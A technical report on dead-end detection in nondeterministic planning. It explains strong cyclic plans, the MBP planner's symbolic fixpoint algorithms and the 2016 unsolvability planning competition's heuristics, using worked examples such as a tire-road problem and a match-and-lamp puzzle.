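# Dead-End Detection and Strong Cyclic Plans in Nondeterministic Planning

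## Dead ends and three kinds of plan under uncertainty

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance what an agent should do to reach a goal. A planner is a program that does this using a model of the possible states, the available actions and the changes each action makes. In classical planning, the oldest form, every action has exactly one result, so a plan is a list of actions. Real actions are less predictable, since a gripper may drop its block or a tire may go flat. Fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning extends the classical model by allowing an action to have several possible outcomes. The model lists every possible outcome, but the planner cannot choose which one occurs. The agent carrying out the plan observes the outcome and continues from there. *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) lists robot planning and the design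 of dialogue agents among the applications of FOND planning.

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, or can no longer be sure of reaching it. In classical planning, dead ends only slow the search, because the planner finds them before execution and backtracks. An agent acting under uncertainty can enter one during execution, so it matters how reliably the planner recognizes actions that close off the goal before the agent takes them. A method that finds every state from which the goal is unreachable may still miss states from which it is reachable but not guaranteed.

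### States, outcomes and policies

Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) set out the standard model in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*. It has a finite set of states, including an initial state and a non-empty set of goal states. A function F(a, s) gives the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. If that set is empty, a is not applicable in s. Classical planning is the special case in which F(a, s) never has more than one member. The model includes which outcomes are possible but not their probabilities, so it does not distinguish a one-in-a-million accident from an outcome with an even chance.

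The planner's input usually describes states through facts that may be true or false, such as "the car has a spare tire", instead of listing every state. It describes each action by the facts the action requires and the facts it changes. With n facts there can be 2ⁿ states, so fifty facts allow more than a quadrillion. A short problem description can therefore define an enormous state space, which strongly affects how much computation is needed to find dead ends.

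FOND planners compute a policy, which assigns an action to each state the agent may reach. A fixed list of actions is usually not enough because the right next action depends on what has happened so far. Following a policy from the initial state produces a sequence of states called a trajectory. A trajectory either ends at the goal, gets stuck in a state where the policy has no applicable action, or goes on forever.

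### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan by how much each guarantees.

A weak plan reaches the goal under at least one possible sequence of action outcomes. To find one, a planner can replace each action that has several outcomes with one deterministic action per outcome, then choose freely among them. Planning researchers call the resulting classical problem the all-outcomes determinization, or the deterministic relaxation. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) defines a weak plan as a classical plan for this problem.

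A strong plan is a policy that reaches the goal in a finite number of steps whatever the outcomes. No trajectory of a strong plan can visit the same state twice, because outcomes that brought the agent back once could bring it back every time. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in their lecture course *AI Planning*, conclude that every execution takes fewer steps than there are states. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, liken a strong plan to a winning strategy against an adversary who picks the outcomes.

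Many ordinary tasks cannot meet that requirement. Nebel and Mattmüller give the examples of hitting a coconut to break it, where a blow may have no effect, and building a house of cards, where a failed move takes the builder further from the goal. No policy can limit the number of attempts in either case, but trying again is still sensible. A strong cyclic plan allows for this. It is a policy under which the agent may go round in a loop, but from every state the policy can lead to, some trajectory of the same policy reaches the goal. Strong plans are exactly the strong cyclic plans without cycles.

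A looping policy succeeds only if the loop eventually ends. To secure this, strong cyclic planning assumes fairness, meaning that an action tried infinitely often in a state produces each of its outcomes infinitely often. Rodriguez and colleagues prove that the strong cyclic plans are precisely the policies whose fair trajectories all reach the goal. An infinite trajectory through finitely many states must visit some state infinitely often, and fairness then forces it to visit everything the policy can reach from that state. If the goal is always reachable, the trajectory must therefore reach it and end, so it cannot be infinite. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) describes fairness informally as the agent meeting only a finite amount of bad luck, as it would if every outcome had some unknown probability above zero. On that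 reading, a strong cyclic plan reaches the goal with probability 1. If each retry works half the time, ten failures in a row happen about once in a thousand runs. But fairness doesn't limit the number of retries. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) points out that when every attempt has a cost, a plan with a loop can become arbitrarily expensive and still count as guaranteed. Researchers disagree about how far to trust retries, and *FONDANT* (2026) presents a planner that does not assume fairness.

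A plan that guarantees success is not necessarily a good plan. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) describes a problem with two solutions: a strong plan of n reliable steps, and a strong cyclic plan that may finish in one step but could also loop indefinitely. The strong cyclic algorithm it examines always returns the n-step plan, even when finishing in one step is far more likely than a long loop. The paper fairly calls this pessimism a limitation of the approach.

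### The road example

A driving problem with seven states is enough to show how the three kinds of plan differ. It is a small variant of Tireworld, a family of planning benchmarks in which a car may get a flat tire. The car starts at A and must reach G. There are spare tires at B but not at M, and X has only one road out.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | to-B | B-ok, B-flat |
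| A | to-M | M-ok, M-flat |
| A | to-X | X |
| B-ok | to-G | G |
| B-flat | fit-spare | B-ok, B-flat |
| M-ok | to-G | G |
| M-flat | none | none |
| X | to-M | M-ok, M-flat |

The policy that begins with to-B assigns to-B to A, fit-spare to B-flat and to-G to B-ok. It can lead to the states A, B-ok, B-flat and G. The goal is reachable from all of them, in one step from B-ok and, with favourable outcomes, in two from A or B-flat, so the policy is a strong cyclic plan. It is not a strong plan, because fit-spare can leave the car at B-flat, and the model allows this to happen every time. If fit-spare always worked, so that its only outcome was B-ok, the policy would be a strong plan. Its only trajectories would be (A, B-ok, G) and (A, B-flat, B-ok, G), both of which reach the goal within three steps.

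A policy that begins with to-M does worse, because it can be at best a weak plan. If the car arrives at M-ok, to-G completes the trip. If it arrives at M-flat, no action is available, so the trip ends there whatever the policy assigns to other states.

Starting with to-X only delays the same risk. The car always reaches X, but it can continue from there only by to-M, which may lead to M-flat.

Doing this for every state gives the following picture (with fit-spare unreliable again, as in the original problem).

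| State | Weak plan | Strong cyclic plan | Strong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B-ok | yes | yes | yes |
| B-flat | yes | yes | no |
| M-ok | yes | yes | yes |
| M-flat | no | no | no |
| X | yes | no | no |
| G | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that did not rely on retries would have to treat A and B-flat as dead ends too, so whether the problem counts as solvable depends on the fairness assumption.

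### M-flat and X

M-flat is a classical dead end, a state from which not even a weak plan exists. X has a weak plan, because a car there can take to-M, arrive safely and drive on to G. But X has no strong cyclic plan, so it is a FOND dead end.

Every classical dead end is also a FOND dead end. A strong cyclic plan from a state must contain at least one path from there to the goal, and that path is a weak plan, so a state with no weak plan has no strong cyclic plan either. The converse is false, as Hofmann and Geffner (2024) point out in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*. X is a counterexample. The literature uses the same term for both kinds of state. Muise and colleagues define a "deadend" as a reachable state from which the goal is not reachable, which covers M-flat but not X. Hofmann and Geffner use "dead-end" for any state without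 a strong cyclic solution, which covers both. What it means to say that a planner avoids dead ends therefore depends on the definition used.

At X, the driver no longer has the way to be sure of reaching G that existed at A. No accident has happened, the tires are sound, and the car may well reach G, which is two actions away.

The same pattern appears in benchmark problems that nobody designed to show it. In Doors, one of the domains that Hofmann and Geffner use, a player crosses a row of rooms and cannot turn back. Doors may open or close at random as the player moves. If the last door is closed, the player needs a key from the first room to open it. A player who leaves the first room without the key may still find the last door open and win, but if it is closed, the player is stuck. The player lost the guarantee of winning several rooms earlier, when every action still looked normal. In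 their Islands domain, by contrast, a person can try to swim between two islands and may drown, so the dead end is a visible accident, like M-flat.

An action is option-destroying in a state if the state has a strong cyclic plan and at least one of the action's outcomes there is a FOND dead end. At A, both to-M and to-X are option-destroying, and to-B is not. After to-M the car may be at M-ok, which has a strong cyclic plan, but to-X always leads to a state without one, and only luck on the next stretch of road can then bring the car to a state that has one. Taking to-M at X is not option-destroying, because X has no strong cyclic plan to lose, so an alarm that goes off only when the agent is about to take to-M at X comes one step too late.

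The closest published term is probably Hofmann and Geffner's "critical" transition, which goes from a state with a strong cyclic solution to a state without one. The transitions from A to M-flat and from A to X are both critical. But an agent can only choose actions, and the action to-M at A includes both a critical transition and a harmless one, so the agent has to accept or refuse them together.

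Because the model has no probabilities, even a minute chance of an irreparable breakdown makes an action option-destroying. If every route carries such a chance, the definition can't distinguish safer actions from riskier ones. If to-B is removed from the road example, A itself becomes a FOND dead end, and none of its actions counts as option-destroying, even if one is much riskier than the other. *OBDD-based Universal Planning* describes a case of this kind, in which a system may be in a good state, a bad state or an unrecoverable failed state, and neither a strong nor a strong cyclic plan exists. Solving such problems requires comparing risks, which FOND planning does not do.

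### What a detector can and cannot catch

A dead-end detector is a test that decides whether to mark a state as a dead end. A sound detector never marks a solvable state, though it may miss some dead ends. A complete detector marks every dead end, though it may also mark some solvable states. Either property is trivial to get alone, by marking nothing or marking everything, but getting both is difficult. Hofmann and Geffner call a set of constraints "sound" when it covers every reachable dead end, which is completeness in this report's terms.

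Both properties depend on what "solvable" means. For a classical detector, a state is solvable if it has a weak plan. X has one, so a sound classical detector cannot mark X as a dead end, even with more computing time or a better implementation.

Such a detector is still useful in FOND planning because the dead ends it reports there are real. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), which applies planning to business processes, explains that letting the planner choose the outcomes of actions can only add plans, never remove them, so if no plan exists under that assumption, none exists without it. The detector in that work also uses relaxed plans, in which facts never become false once they are true, and its reports stay correct for the same reason. Each simplification keeps the detector sound but makes it miss more dead ends. The paper calls the choosing of outcomes "a very strong simplification", and its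 figures give some idea of how far a weak plan is from a guarantee. The planner found weak plans for 441,884 of 548,987 problem instances, about 80%. Around half of the actions in those plans were nondeterministic, and they typically produced outcomes that the plan had to record as failed.

At A, a perfect classical detector marks M-flat as a dead end, which is enough to rule out to-M but not to-X. To rule out to-X, a planner has to reason backward from M-flat. Because M-flat is a dead end, to-M is unacceptable at X. That leaves X with no acceptable action, so to-X is unacceptable at A. The planner MBP does this backward reasoning for a whole problem at once by computing every state that still has a guaranteed plan.

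A missed dead end only wastes computing time if the planner fully checks its finished policy before anyone acts on it. If an agent instead tests only its next action and then takes it, a miss can make the goal unreachable. False alarms rule out safe routes, so a planner that relies on them may report that no plan exists when one does.

### The price of a perfect detector

A sound and complete detector for FOND dead ends determines whether a strong cyclic plan exists from any given state. This is the plan existence problem, whose computational complexity is known.

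Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. With nondeterministic actions and full observability, planning becomes EXPTIME-complete, among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved this for plans that must reach the goal with at least a required probability. His hardness proof sets that probability to 1, so it also covers planning without probabilities, as Rintanen (2004) observes in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*.

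Rintanen's proof shows that the extra difficulty comes from having to handle every outcome of an action. Rintanen considers a computation in which some steps need only one continuation to succeed and others need all of them to succeed. He translates the first kind of step into a choice among several deterministic actions, and the second into a single nondeterministic action whose outcomes are all the continuations. The computation then accepts its input exactly when the planning problem has a strong plan. Computations of this kind, limited to polynomial memory, solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. Without the second kind of step, only choices remain, and the difficulty falls to PSPACE, the level of classical planning. A classical detector ignores the requirement to handle every outcome when it passes X.

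In the other direction, Rintanen notes that one can handle plans with loops by writing out the whole state space, which is exponentially large, and running an algorithm whose time is polynomial in the number of states. *FONDANT* gives strong planning the same classification, so dropping loops does not make the problem easier in the worst case. Littman also considered plans restricted to a polynomial number of steps. That problem is still PSPACE-complete, so a perfect test remains computationally hard even if it looks only a moderate distance ahead.

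Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and an EXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them. So no dead-end detector can be sound, complete and applicable to every FOND problem while running in polynomial time. The matching conclusion for classical dead ends depends on the nearly universal but unproved belief that some PSPACE problems can't be solved in polynomial time. If PSPACE and EXPTIME also differ, as most theorists expect, then even a perfect classical planner, consulted a polynomial number of times, cannot settle every FOND problem. Hofmann and Geffner write that FOND planning also requires exponential space, but the completeness result does not establish this, since nobody has shown that any EXPTIME problem needs more than polynomial memory.

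These results concern the worst case and how difficulty grows with the size of the description. The road example is still easy, and tests that exploit the structure of one domain can still work quickly. In Doors, a player beyond the first room without the key is at a dead end unless already standing before an open last door, and checking this takes no search, however many rooms there are. A detector meant for arbitrary problems has no such rule, and on some inputs it must take exponential time, miss dead ends or report ones that do not exist.

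## MBP: computing every state that still has a guaranteed plan

A sound and complete detector of FOND dead ends must take exponential time on some problems, but a planner can still try to build one. The Model Based Planner (MBP) does this by computing, before the agent acts, the set of all states that still have a guaranteed plan. Every state outside that set is a dead end. MBP's developers, mainly at ITC-IRST, a research institute in Trento, Italy, took their methods from model checking, which engineers use to verify that a circuit or program with finitely many states meets its specification.

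Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998), in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, gave a procedure that finds a strong plan whenever one exists. Their other 1998 paper, *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains*, covers problems without a strong plan. The planner looks for a trial-and-error plan, such as trying to pick up a block until it works, and relies on an early form of the fairness assumption. Daniele, Traverso and Vardi (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, formally defined these plans and proved that their algorithm returns a strong cyclic plan if there is one and otherwise stops and reports failure. In a 2003 article, Cimatti and colleagues gave algorithms for weak, strong and strong cyclic plans and proved all three correct and complete.

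Daniele, Traverso and Vardi wrote their definition in temporal logic, a language for conditions on how a system develops over time. In CTL, one such logic, EF goal means that some run reaches the goal, which is the requirement for a weak plan. AF goal means that every run reaches the goal, which is the requirement for a strong plan. AG EF goal means that at every point of every run, some continuation still reaches the goal. This is the requirement for a strong cyclic plan if a run counts as staying at the goal once it arrives.

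### Growing the weak and strong regions

The constructions for weak and strong plans start from the goal and work backward. Let S_G be the set of goal states and F(a, s), as before, the set of states that may follow action a in state s. For any set of states T, one can ask which states lie one step before it, and there are two ways to answer:

WeakPre(T) = { s : some action a has F(a, s) ∩ T ≠ ∅ }

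StrongPre(T) = { s : some action a has F(a, s) ≠ ∅ and F(a, s) ⊆ T }

From a state in WeakPre(T), the agent can take an action that may lead into T, while from a state in StrongPre(T), it can take one that is certain to lead there. Nebel and Mattmüller call these sets preimages and define them for one action at a time.

The weak region starts as W₀ = S_G and grows by the rule Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ WeakPre(Wᵢ). After i rounds it contains exactly the states from which a favourable run reaches the goal in at most i steps. Each round adds at least one state until the region reaches a fixpoint, where another round would add nothing, so the growth ends after at most as many rounds as there are states. The states outside the final region are the classical dead ends, since none of their actions has an outcome inside it.

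The strong region starts as R₀ = S_G and grows by the rule Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ StrongPre(Rᵢ). Each state added in round i has an action whose outcomes were all added earlier, so an agent that keeps choosing such actions reaches the goal within i steps, whatever the outcomes. Once the region stops growing, every action applicable in a state outside it has at least one outcome that is also outside. An adversary who picks the outcomes can keep the agent there forever, so no strong plan exists from those states. Because each state is added in the earliest possible round, the resulting policy also minimizes the worst-case number of steps to the goal. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso accordingly describe the plans from their 1998 strong planning procedure as optimal.

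### Eliminating dead ends

Neither construction gives exactly the states that have a strong cyclic plan. In the road example, the weak region includes X, where the driver has no guarantee of reaching the goal. The strong region leaves out B-flat, even though it has a strong cyclic plan, because fit-spare may leave the car at B-flat and a state can enter the strong region only if all the outcomes of some action are already inside. Under fairness, fit-spare can't fail forever, so the driver can repeat it until it works.

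The strong cyclic construction therefore starts with every state and removes those it finds to be bad. Hofmann and Geffner give a simple version, similar to the algorithm of Daniele, Traverso and Vardi. Their version keeps a set D of marked states, initially empty, and a list of available actions for each state.

1. At every unmarked state, delete each action that has at least one outcome in D.
2. Mark every unmarked state from which no path of remaining actions leads to the goal, even with favourable outcomes.
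3. Repeat both steps until a round marks no new state.

The following table runs all three constructions on the road example.

| Round | Added to the weak region | Added to the strong region | Actions deleted by elimination | States marked by elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | G | G | none | none |
| 1 | B-ok, M-ok | B-ok, M-ok | none | M-flat |
| 2 | A, B-flat, X | none, so it stops | to-M at A and at X | X |
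| 3 | none, so it stops | | to-X at A | none, so it stops |
| Final region | all except M-flat | G, B-ok, M-ok | | unmarked: G, A, B-ok, B-flat, M-ok |

In the first round, D is empty, so the procedure deletes nothing and marks exactly the states outside the weak region. A perfect classical detector would find the same states. Later rounds find the FOND dead ends that such a detector would miss. In the road example, the second round finds X.

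A long road does not by itself require more rounds. If several towns lay in a row before X, with no other way out, the procedure would mark all of them together with X, because deleting to-M at X removes all their paths to G. An extra round is needed when an action may lead either to safety or to a dead end. Suppose a junction Y had a single action, leading either to G or to X. Y would stay unmarked in round 2, since it still has a direct path to G. In round 3 the procedure would delete the action, because X is now in D, and then mark Y.

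The deletions also identify every option-destroying action. When the procedure stops, the actions missing from an unmarked state are exactly those with a FOND dead end among their outcomes. At A, these are to-M and to-X. An agent that takes only the remaining actions can't enter a dead end, but it must still choose among them in a way that makes progress toward the goal.

If the initial state is marked, no strong cyclic plan exists and the procedure returns no policy. Jensen and Veloso addressed this case in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*. Their planner, UMOP, includes the earlier strong and strong cyclic algorithms and adds an "optimistic" one that can produce a plausible policy for some problems with no guaranteed plan.

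### Why elimination is sound and complete

Hofmann and Geffner's theorem states that the procedure marks a state if and only if the state has no strong cyclic plan, so the detector is sound and complete in the terms used here.

For soundness, take a state s with a strong cyclic plan, and let P be the set containing s and every state the plan can lead to from s. The procedure never marks a state in P or deletes an action that the plan uses there. Suppose it did, and consider the first time. If it deleted an action, that action had an outcome already in D. This is impossible because every outcome of the plan's actions lies in P, and the procedure had not yet marked any state in P. If it marked a state, that state had no remaining path to the goal. This is also impossible because the plan supplies a path from every state in P, and the procedure had not yet deleted any of the plan's actions.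 Therefore s stays unmarked.

Hofmann and Geffner's own proof of this half follows a single successful run of the plan. An action on that run may have other outcomes that lie off it, and the proof doesn't show that these are unmarked. Considering all of P at once shows this, so the theorem still holds.

Completeness requires that every unmarked state has a strong cyclic plan. When the procedure stops, each unmarked state has a path to the goal through remaining actions. Let the policy choose the first action on a shortest such path. The procedure deletes any action that can lead to a marked state, so every outcome of the chosen action is unmarked and the agent never leaves the unmarked states. At least one outcome is also a step closer to the goal. The agent can therefore reach the goal from every state the policy can lead to, which is the definition of a strong cyclic plan. At B-flat, for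 example, the goal is two steps away. Fit-spare reduces the distance to one if it succeeds and leaves it at two if it fails.

The same policy works from every unmarked state, including M-ok, which a car following the policy from A would never visit. Planning researchers call such a policy a universal plan. It is useful when something outside the model moves the agent to an unexpected state, because the policy already assigns an action there if a guaranteed plan exists from that state.

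Nebel and Mattmüller write the computation as two nested loops, which suits a program that works with whole sets. The outer loop keeps a shrinking set C of candidate good states, beginning with all states. For each C, the inner loop grows a set K from the goal:

K₀ = S_G

Kⱼ₊₁ = Kⱼ ∪ { s : some action a has F(a, s) ∩ Kⱼ ≠ ∅ and F(a, s) ⊆ C }

When K stops growing, it becomes the next C. The outer loop ends when C no longer changes, and the states outside C are then the marked ones.

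The formula requires a single action to meet both conditions. Suppose a driver at X could also wait, staying at X. Waiting is safe but makes no progress, while to-M may make progress but risks M-flat. If different actions could meet the two conditions, X would wrongly count as good, even though the driver must either wait forever or risk M-flat.

With n states, each loop runs at most n times, so there are at most about n² iterations, each taking time polynomial in n. But a problem with only twenty facts can have about a million states, making n² about a trillion. Nebel and Mattmüller say the algorithm typically requires a great deal of computation, especially if the program handles states one at a time.

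### Binary decision diagrams

Symbolic model checking represents a set of states without listing them, using a rule that gives 1 for members of the set and 0 for everything else. A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores the rule as a network of tests in a fixed order. Each test checks whether one fact is true and has a yes branch and a no branch, and every path ends at 1 or 0. The software merges identical parts of the network and drops tests whose two branches lead to the same place.

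With fifty facts, the set of states in which the car has a spare tire has about 563 trillion members, but its diagram has only one test. The set of states in which an even number of the fifty facts are true is just as large. Its diagram needs 99 tests, because at each fact it matters only whether the number of true facts so far is odd or even. A diagram's size depends on how regular the set is, so a set with trillions of members may need a smaller diagram than an irregular set of a few thousand.

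*Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2000) describes how MBP uses these diagrams. MBP's developers built it on NuSMV, a symbolic model checker from ITC-IRST and Carnegie Mellon University, and CUDD, a software package for decision diagrams. MBP turns the problem description into diagrams, then runs the planning algorithm on them.

To go backward, a planner of this kind needs a diagram for the possible steps as well as for sets of states. The diagram covers two copies of the facts, one for the state s before an action and one for the state s′ after it. Write Step(s, a, s′) for the statement that s′ is a possible result of a in s. The preimages for an action a are then logical formulas:

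weak preimage: there is an s′ with Step(s, a, s′) and s′ in T

strong preimage: a is applicable in s, and for every s′, if Step(s, a, s′) then s′ is in T

Standard operations on diagrams evaluate such formulas for all states at once. With a fixed order of tests, each set has exactly one reduced diagram, so the planner can tell that a region has stopped growing by comparing two diagrams, without going through the sets' members.

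After the planner has computed the region, recognizing a dead end takes little computation. Looking up a state means following one path through the diagram, which takes at most one test per fact. To check an action, the agent looks up each of its outcomes. Almost all the computation happens before execution, and the check during execution detects every dead end in the model. If the model omits a possible outcome, though, MBP may still approve an action that leads to a dead end.

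### When the diagrams grow too large

The order of the tests can decide whether a diagram fits in memory. For example, a problem might have twenty-five vans, each with one fact recording whether it is loaded and another recording whether it has fuel. A diagram of the states in which at least one van is both loaded and fuelled needs fifty tests if it tests the two facts of each van together. If it tests all the loading facts first, it needs a separate branch for every combination of loaded vans, and about 67 million tests in total. Finding a good order is difficult, and for some sets every order gives an enormous diagram. With n facts there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different sets of states, too many for each to have a short description of any kind.

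Even when a region has a small diagram, the planner may need much larger diagrams to compute it. Combining two diagrams can produce one whose size approaches the product of their sizes. Computing a preimage takes many such combinations, so the planner may run out of memory in the middle of a round even if the result would have been compact.

The computation can also take too many rounds. Suppose fifty facts are the digits of a binary counter, an action advances the counter by one, and the goal is its highest value. Each backward round adds only one state, so completing the weak region takes more than a quadrillion rounds, even though its diagram stays small. Because FOND plan existence is EXPTIME-complete, no fast method of choosing the variable order can keep both the diagrams and the number of rounds small on every problem.

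### How MBP performed

Cimatti and colleagues reported in 2003 that MBP compared well with the leading planners of the time, in both speed and the range of problems it could express. MBP could plan for agents that observe everything, nothing or part of the state, according to *MBP*, a description of the system that Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues wrote for a planning conference that year. With full observation, MBP could also handle goals about the whole course of events instead of only the final state. The conference demonstration used robot navigation with moving obstacles and doors that open and close unpredictably.

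These were the developers' own assessments, and other planners soon outperformed MBP on standard benchmarks. Gamer, which also uses decision diagrams, won the FOND track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) describes Gamer as much more efficient than MBP. The difference came from how each planner used the diagrams.

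*Simple and Fast Strong Cyclic Planning for Fully-Observable Nondeterministic Planning Problems*, by Fu, Ng and colleagues, compares the diagram-based planners MBP and Gamer with FIP, their 2011 planner, which builds its policy from classical plans. The tests used four domains from the 2008 competition: Blocksworld, Faults, First-responders and Forest. In Blocksworld, where a robot rearranges piles of blocks, FIP solved every problem within the limit of 1,200 seconds per problem, while neither MBP nor Gamer solved more than ten. One likely reason is that a block can have at most one other block directly on top of it, so a diagram that tests the blocks one after another has to distinguish the many combinations of blocks that already have something on top.

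Decision diagrams do better when the sets of states are regular. In Hunter-Prey, a pursuit domain, MBP beat another planner based on classical search because MBP's diagrams compressed the sets more than the other planner's method did. The other planner won by a wide margin on robot navigation and a nondeterministic version of Blocksworld.

Much of the gap comes from how much of the state space each approach examines. Nebel and Mattmüller explain that the nested loops consider all of it, while a planner that extends one policy step by step often examines only a small part. Starting from A in the road example, such a planner might try to-B first, find a way to handle B-flat, and finish with a policy that involves four states. It would never need to determine whether X or M-flat is a dead end.

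This is enough for an agent that follows the finished policy. But it doesn't show whether taking an action outside the policy would lose the guarantee of reaching G, for example if a driver at A took to-X. MBP's region contains that answer for every state and action in the model, while the faster planners would have to start another search to find it.

*FONDANT* notes that several later methods for strong planning stopped computing the whole region, and that the newest planner based on repeated replanning is the fastest in practice. Decision diagrams still run into difficulty on large problems, including a set of safety benchmarks in 2026. *FONDANT* uses antichains, another compact way to represent sets of states.

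## The 2016 competition in proving that no plan exists

MBP's region determines which states in a model are dead ends, but computing it can take more time or memory than a planner has. Testing one state at a time can take less of both, but the test will miss some dead ends. Researchers in classical planning have developed many such tests, and in 2016 the first Unsolvability International Planning Competition compared them on problems that have no plan. A problem has no plan exactly when its initial state is a classical dead end, and every state reachable from it is then also a dead end. A planner that recognizes dead ends early can therefore dismiss most of the state space without searching it.

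Ståhlberg (2017), in *Tailoring Pattern Databases for Unsolvable Planning Instances*, notes that every benchmark in earlier planning competitions was solvable, so entrants had little use for techniques for proving that no plan exists. Unsolvable problems matter in practice. In computer security, for example, a system counts as safe if the planning problem that models an attack on it has no solution. When Muise and Lipovetzky (2015) proposed the new competition in *Unplannability IPC Track*, they were also thinking of planning under uncertainty, where a planner must detect when a deterministic approximation of its problem has no solution.

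### Rules, domains and entrants

According to the organizers' page, *Unsolvability International Planning Competition*, each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem and had to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". Only a correct "unsolvable" earned a point, and speed broke ties. The organizers included solvable problems, some of them hard, so that a planner could not answer "unsolvable" whenever its search took too long. A single false "unsolvable" disqualified a planner from the whole domain, whereas failing to recognize an unsolvable problem lost it at most one point.

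The competition had fifteen domains. Several involved a limited resource, such as fuel for trucks, energy for rovers or money for a buyer. Others were puzzles, including peg solitaire, sliding tiles and Tetris. In Bottleneck, agents must cross a grid whose tiles become impassable once an agent has stepped on them, and there is always one more agent than can cross.

The entrants took very different approaches. Reachlunch used an algorithm from hardware verification, and iProverPlan used a theorem prover for first-order logic. *SymPA* (Torralba, 2016) describes a planner that explores sets of states with binary decision diagrams, as MBP does, but drops variables from the problem when the diagrams grow too large. *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* (Haslum, 2016) describes a planner that solves a simplified version of the problem and makes that version more realistic each time the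 resulting plan fails in the original problem.

The winner was Aidos, a portfolio planner, which runs several methods one after another. According to the release notes of its code, *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020), each of its three versions proved more problems unsolvable than any other competitor did. SymPA was the runner-up.

### Delete relaxation and the match-and-lamp example

Delete relaxation ignores that actions can make facts false, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. To test a state, the planner starts with the facts that are true there and adds every fact that an applicable action makes true. It repeats this with the larger set until no new facts appear. If a goal fact is still missing, the state is a dead end. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the test takes polynomial time.

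In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) show why the test is sound. Let U be the set of facts still missing at the end. In any state where all of U is false, an applicable action requires only facts outside U. The procedure has already applied that action, so everything it adds is also outside U. No sequence of actions can therefore make a fact in U true. Eriksson and colleagues add that a family of popular heuristics, including h^max, gives infinite estimates for exactly the states that delete relaxation finds. These heuristics therefore detect the same dead ends, although their distance estimates differ.

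The test misses dead ends that arise when something runs out. Suppose someone has one match and wants to light two lamps. The facts are has-match, lit-1 and lit-2. The action light-1 requires has-match, adds lit-1 and deletes has-match, and light-2 does the same for the other lamp. No plan exists, because lighting either lamp uses up the match. In the relaxed problem the match remains, so the first round adds both lit-1 and lit-2, and the test doesn't detect the dead end.

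Jörg Hoffmann, who also worked on several of the 2016 entrants, sorted benchmark domains into four classes by their dead ends. In an undirected domain, the agent can undo every action, so solvable problems contain no dead ends. In a harmless domain, the agent cannot undo every action, but no action leads to a dead end. In a recognized domain, dead ends exist and delete relaxation finds all of them. In an unrecognized domain, the worst class, delete relaxation misses some dead ends. This class includes the card game FreeCell and Mystery, a transport domain with limited fuel.

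The search effort wasted on an unrecognized dead end depends on its depth, meaning how far a search can continue before the test detects a dead end. With ten matches and eleven lamps, the initial state is already a dead end, but delete relaxation detects none until all ten matches are gone. By then a search may have gone through more than 350,000 states, all of them dead ends.

*Django* (Gnad, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2016) reports results on 183 unsolvable problems from eight domains. A search without a dead-end test proved 66 of them unsolvable by visiting every reachable state. With h^max as the test, the number rose only to 78, and eleven of the twelve additional problems came from the Bottleneck domain.

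### Critical-path heuristics

The critical-path heuristics, written h^m, keep track of which facts can be true together. They consider conjunctions, or combinations of facts, with up to m members. Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016), in *CLone*, set out the definition, which works backward from the goal. Suppose the agent wants to make all the facts in a conjunction C true, and a is the last action it takes. Action a must add at least one fact in C and delete none of them. Just before a, the facts that a requires and the remaining facts of C must already be true:

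R(C, a) = (C without the facts that a adds) ∪ (the facts that a requires)

The estimated distance from a state s to C is then:

- 0 if all of C is true in s
- otherwise, if C has at most m facts, 1 plus the smallest value of h^m(s, R(C, a)) over all suitable actions a
- otherwise, the largest value of h^m(s, C′) over all subsets C′ of C with at most m facts

If no action is suitable, the value is infinite. The last case simplifies the problem by treating a large conjunction as no harder to reach than its hardest small part. This makes the test sound, because a plan that reaches the whole conjunction must also reach every part of it, so the whole conjunction is unreachable if any part is.

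With m = 1, the heuristic is h^max, which does not detect the dead end in the two-lamp problem. With m = 2, it evaluates the goal {lit-1, lit-2} as a pair. If light-1 comes last, lit-2 and has-match must both be true beforehand. But the only action that adds lit-2 is light-2, which deletes has-match, and no action adds has-match. No action can therefore be the last step in achieving the pair {lit-2, has-match}, so its value is infinite. The same holds with the lamps exchanged, so h² proves that the initial state is a dead end.

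Now suppose there are k matches and k+1 lamps, with one fact for each match and each lamp. The heuristic h^k fails because it considers at most k lamps at a time, and there are enough matches to light any k of them. The heuristic h^(k+1) succeeds, starting from the conjunction of all k+1 lit lamps. Each step back replaces one lit lamp with the match that lit it, so the conjunction always has k+1 members. After k steps, it contains one lit lamp and all k matches. Lighting that last lamp would use up a match that the conjunction still requires, so no action is suitable and the value is infinite.

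The computation required grows exponentially with k. One match and two lamps give six conjunctions of up to two facts, while ten matches and eleven lamps give about 1.4 million conjunctions of up to eleven. No fixed m is enough for every number of matches, although for any single problem, every classical dead end can be found with a large enough m.

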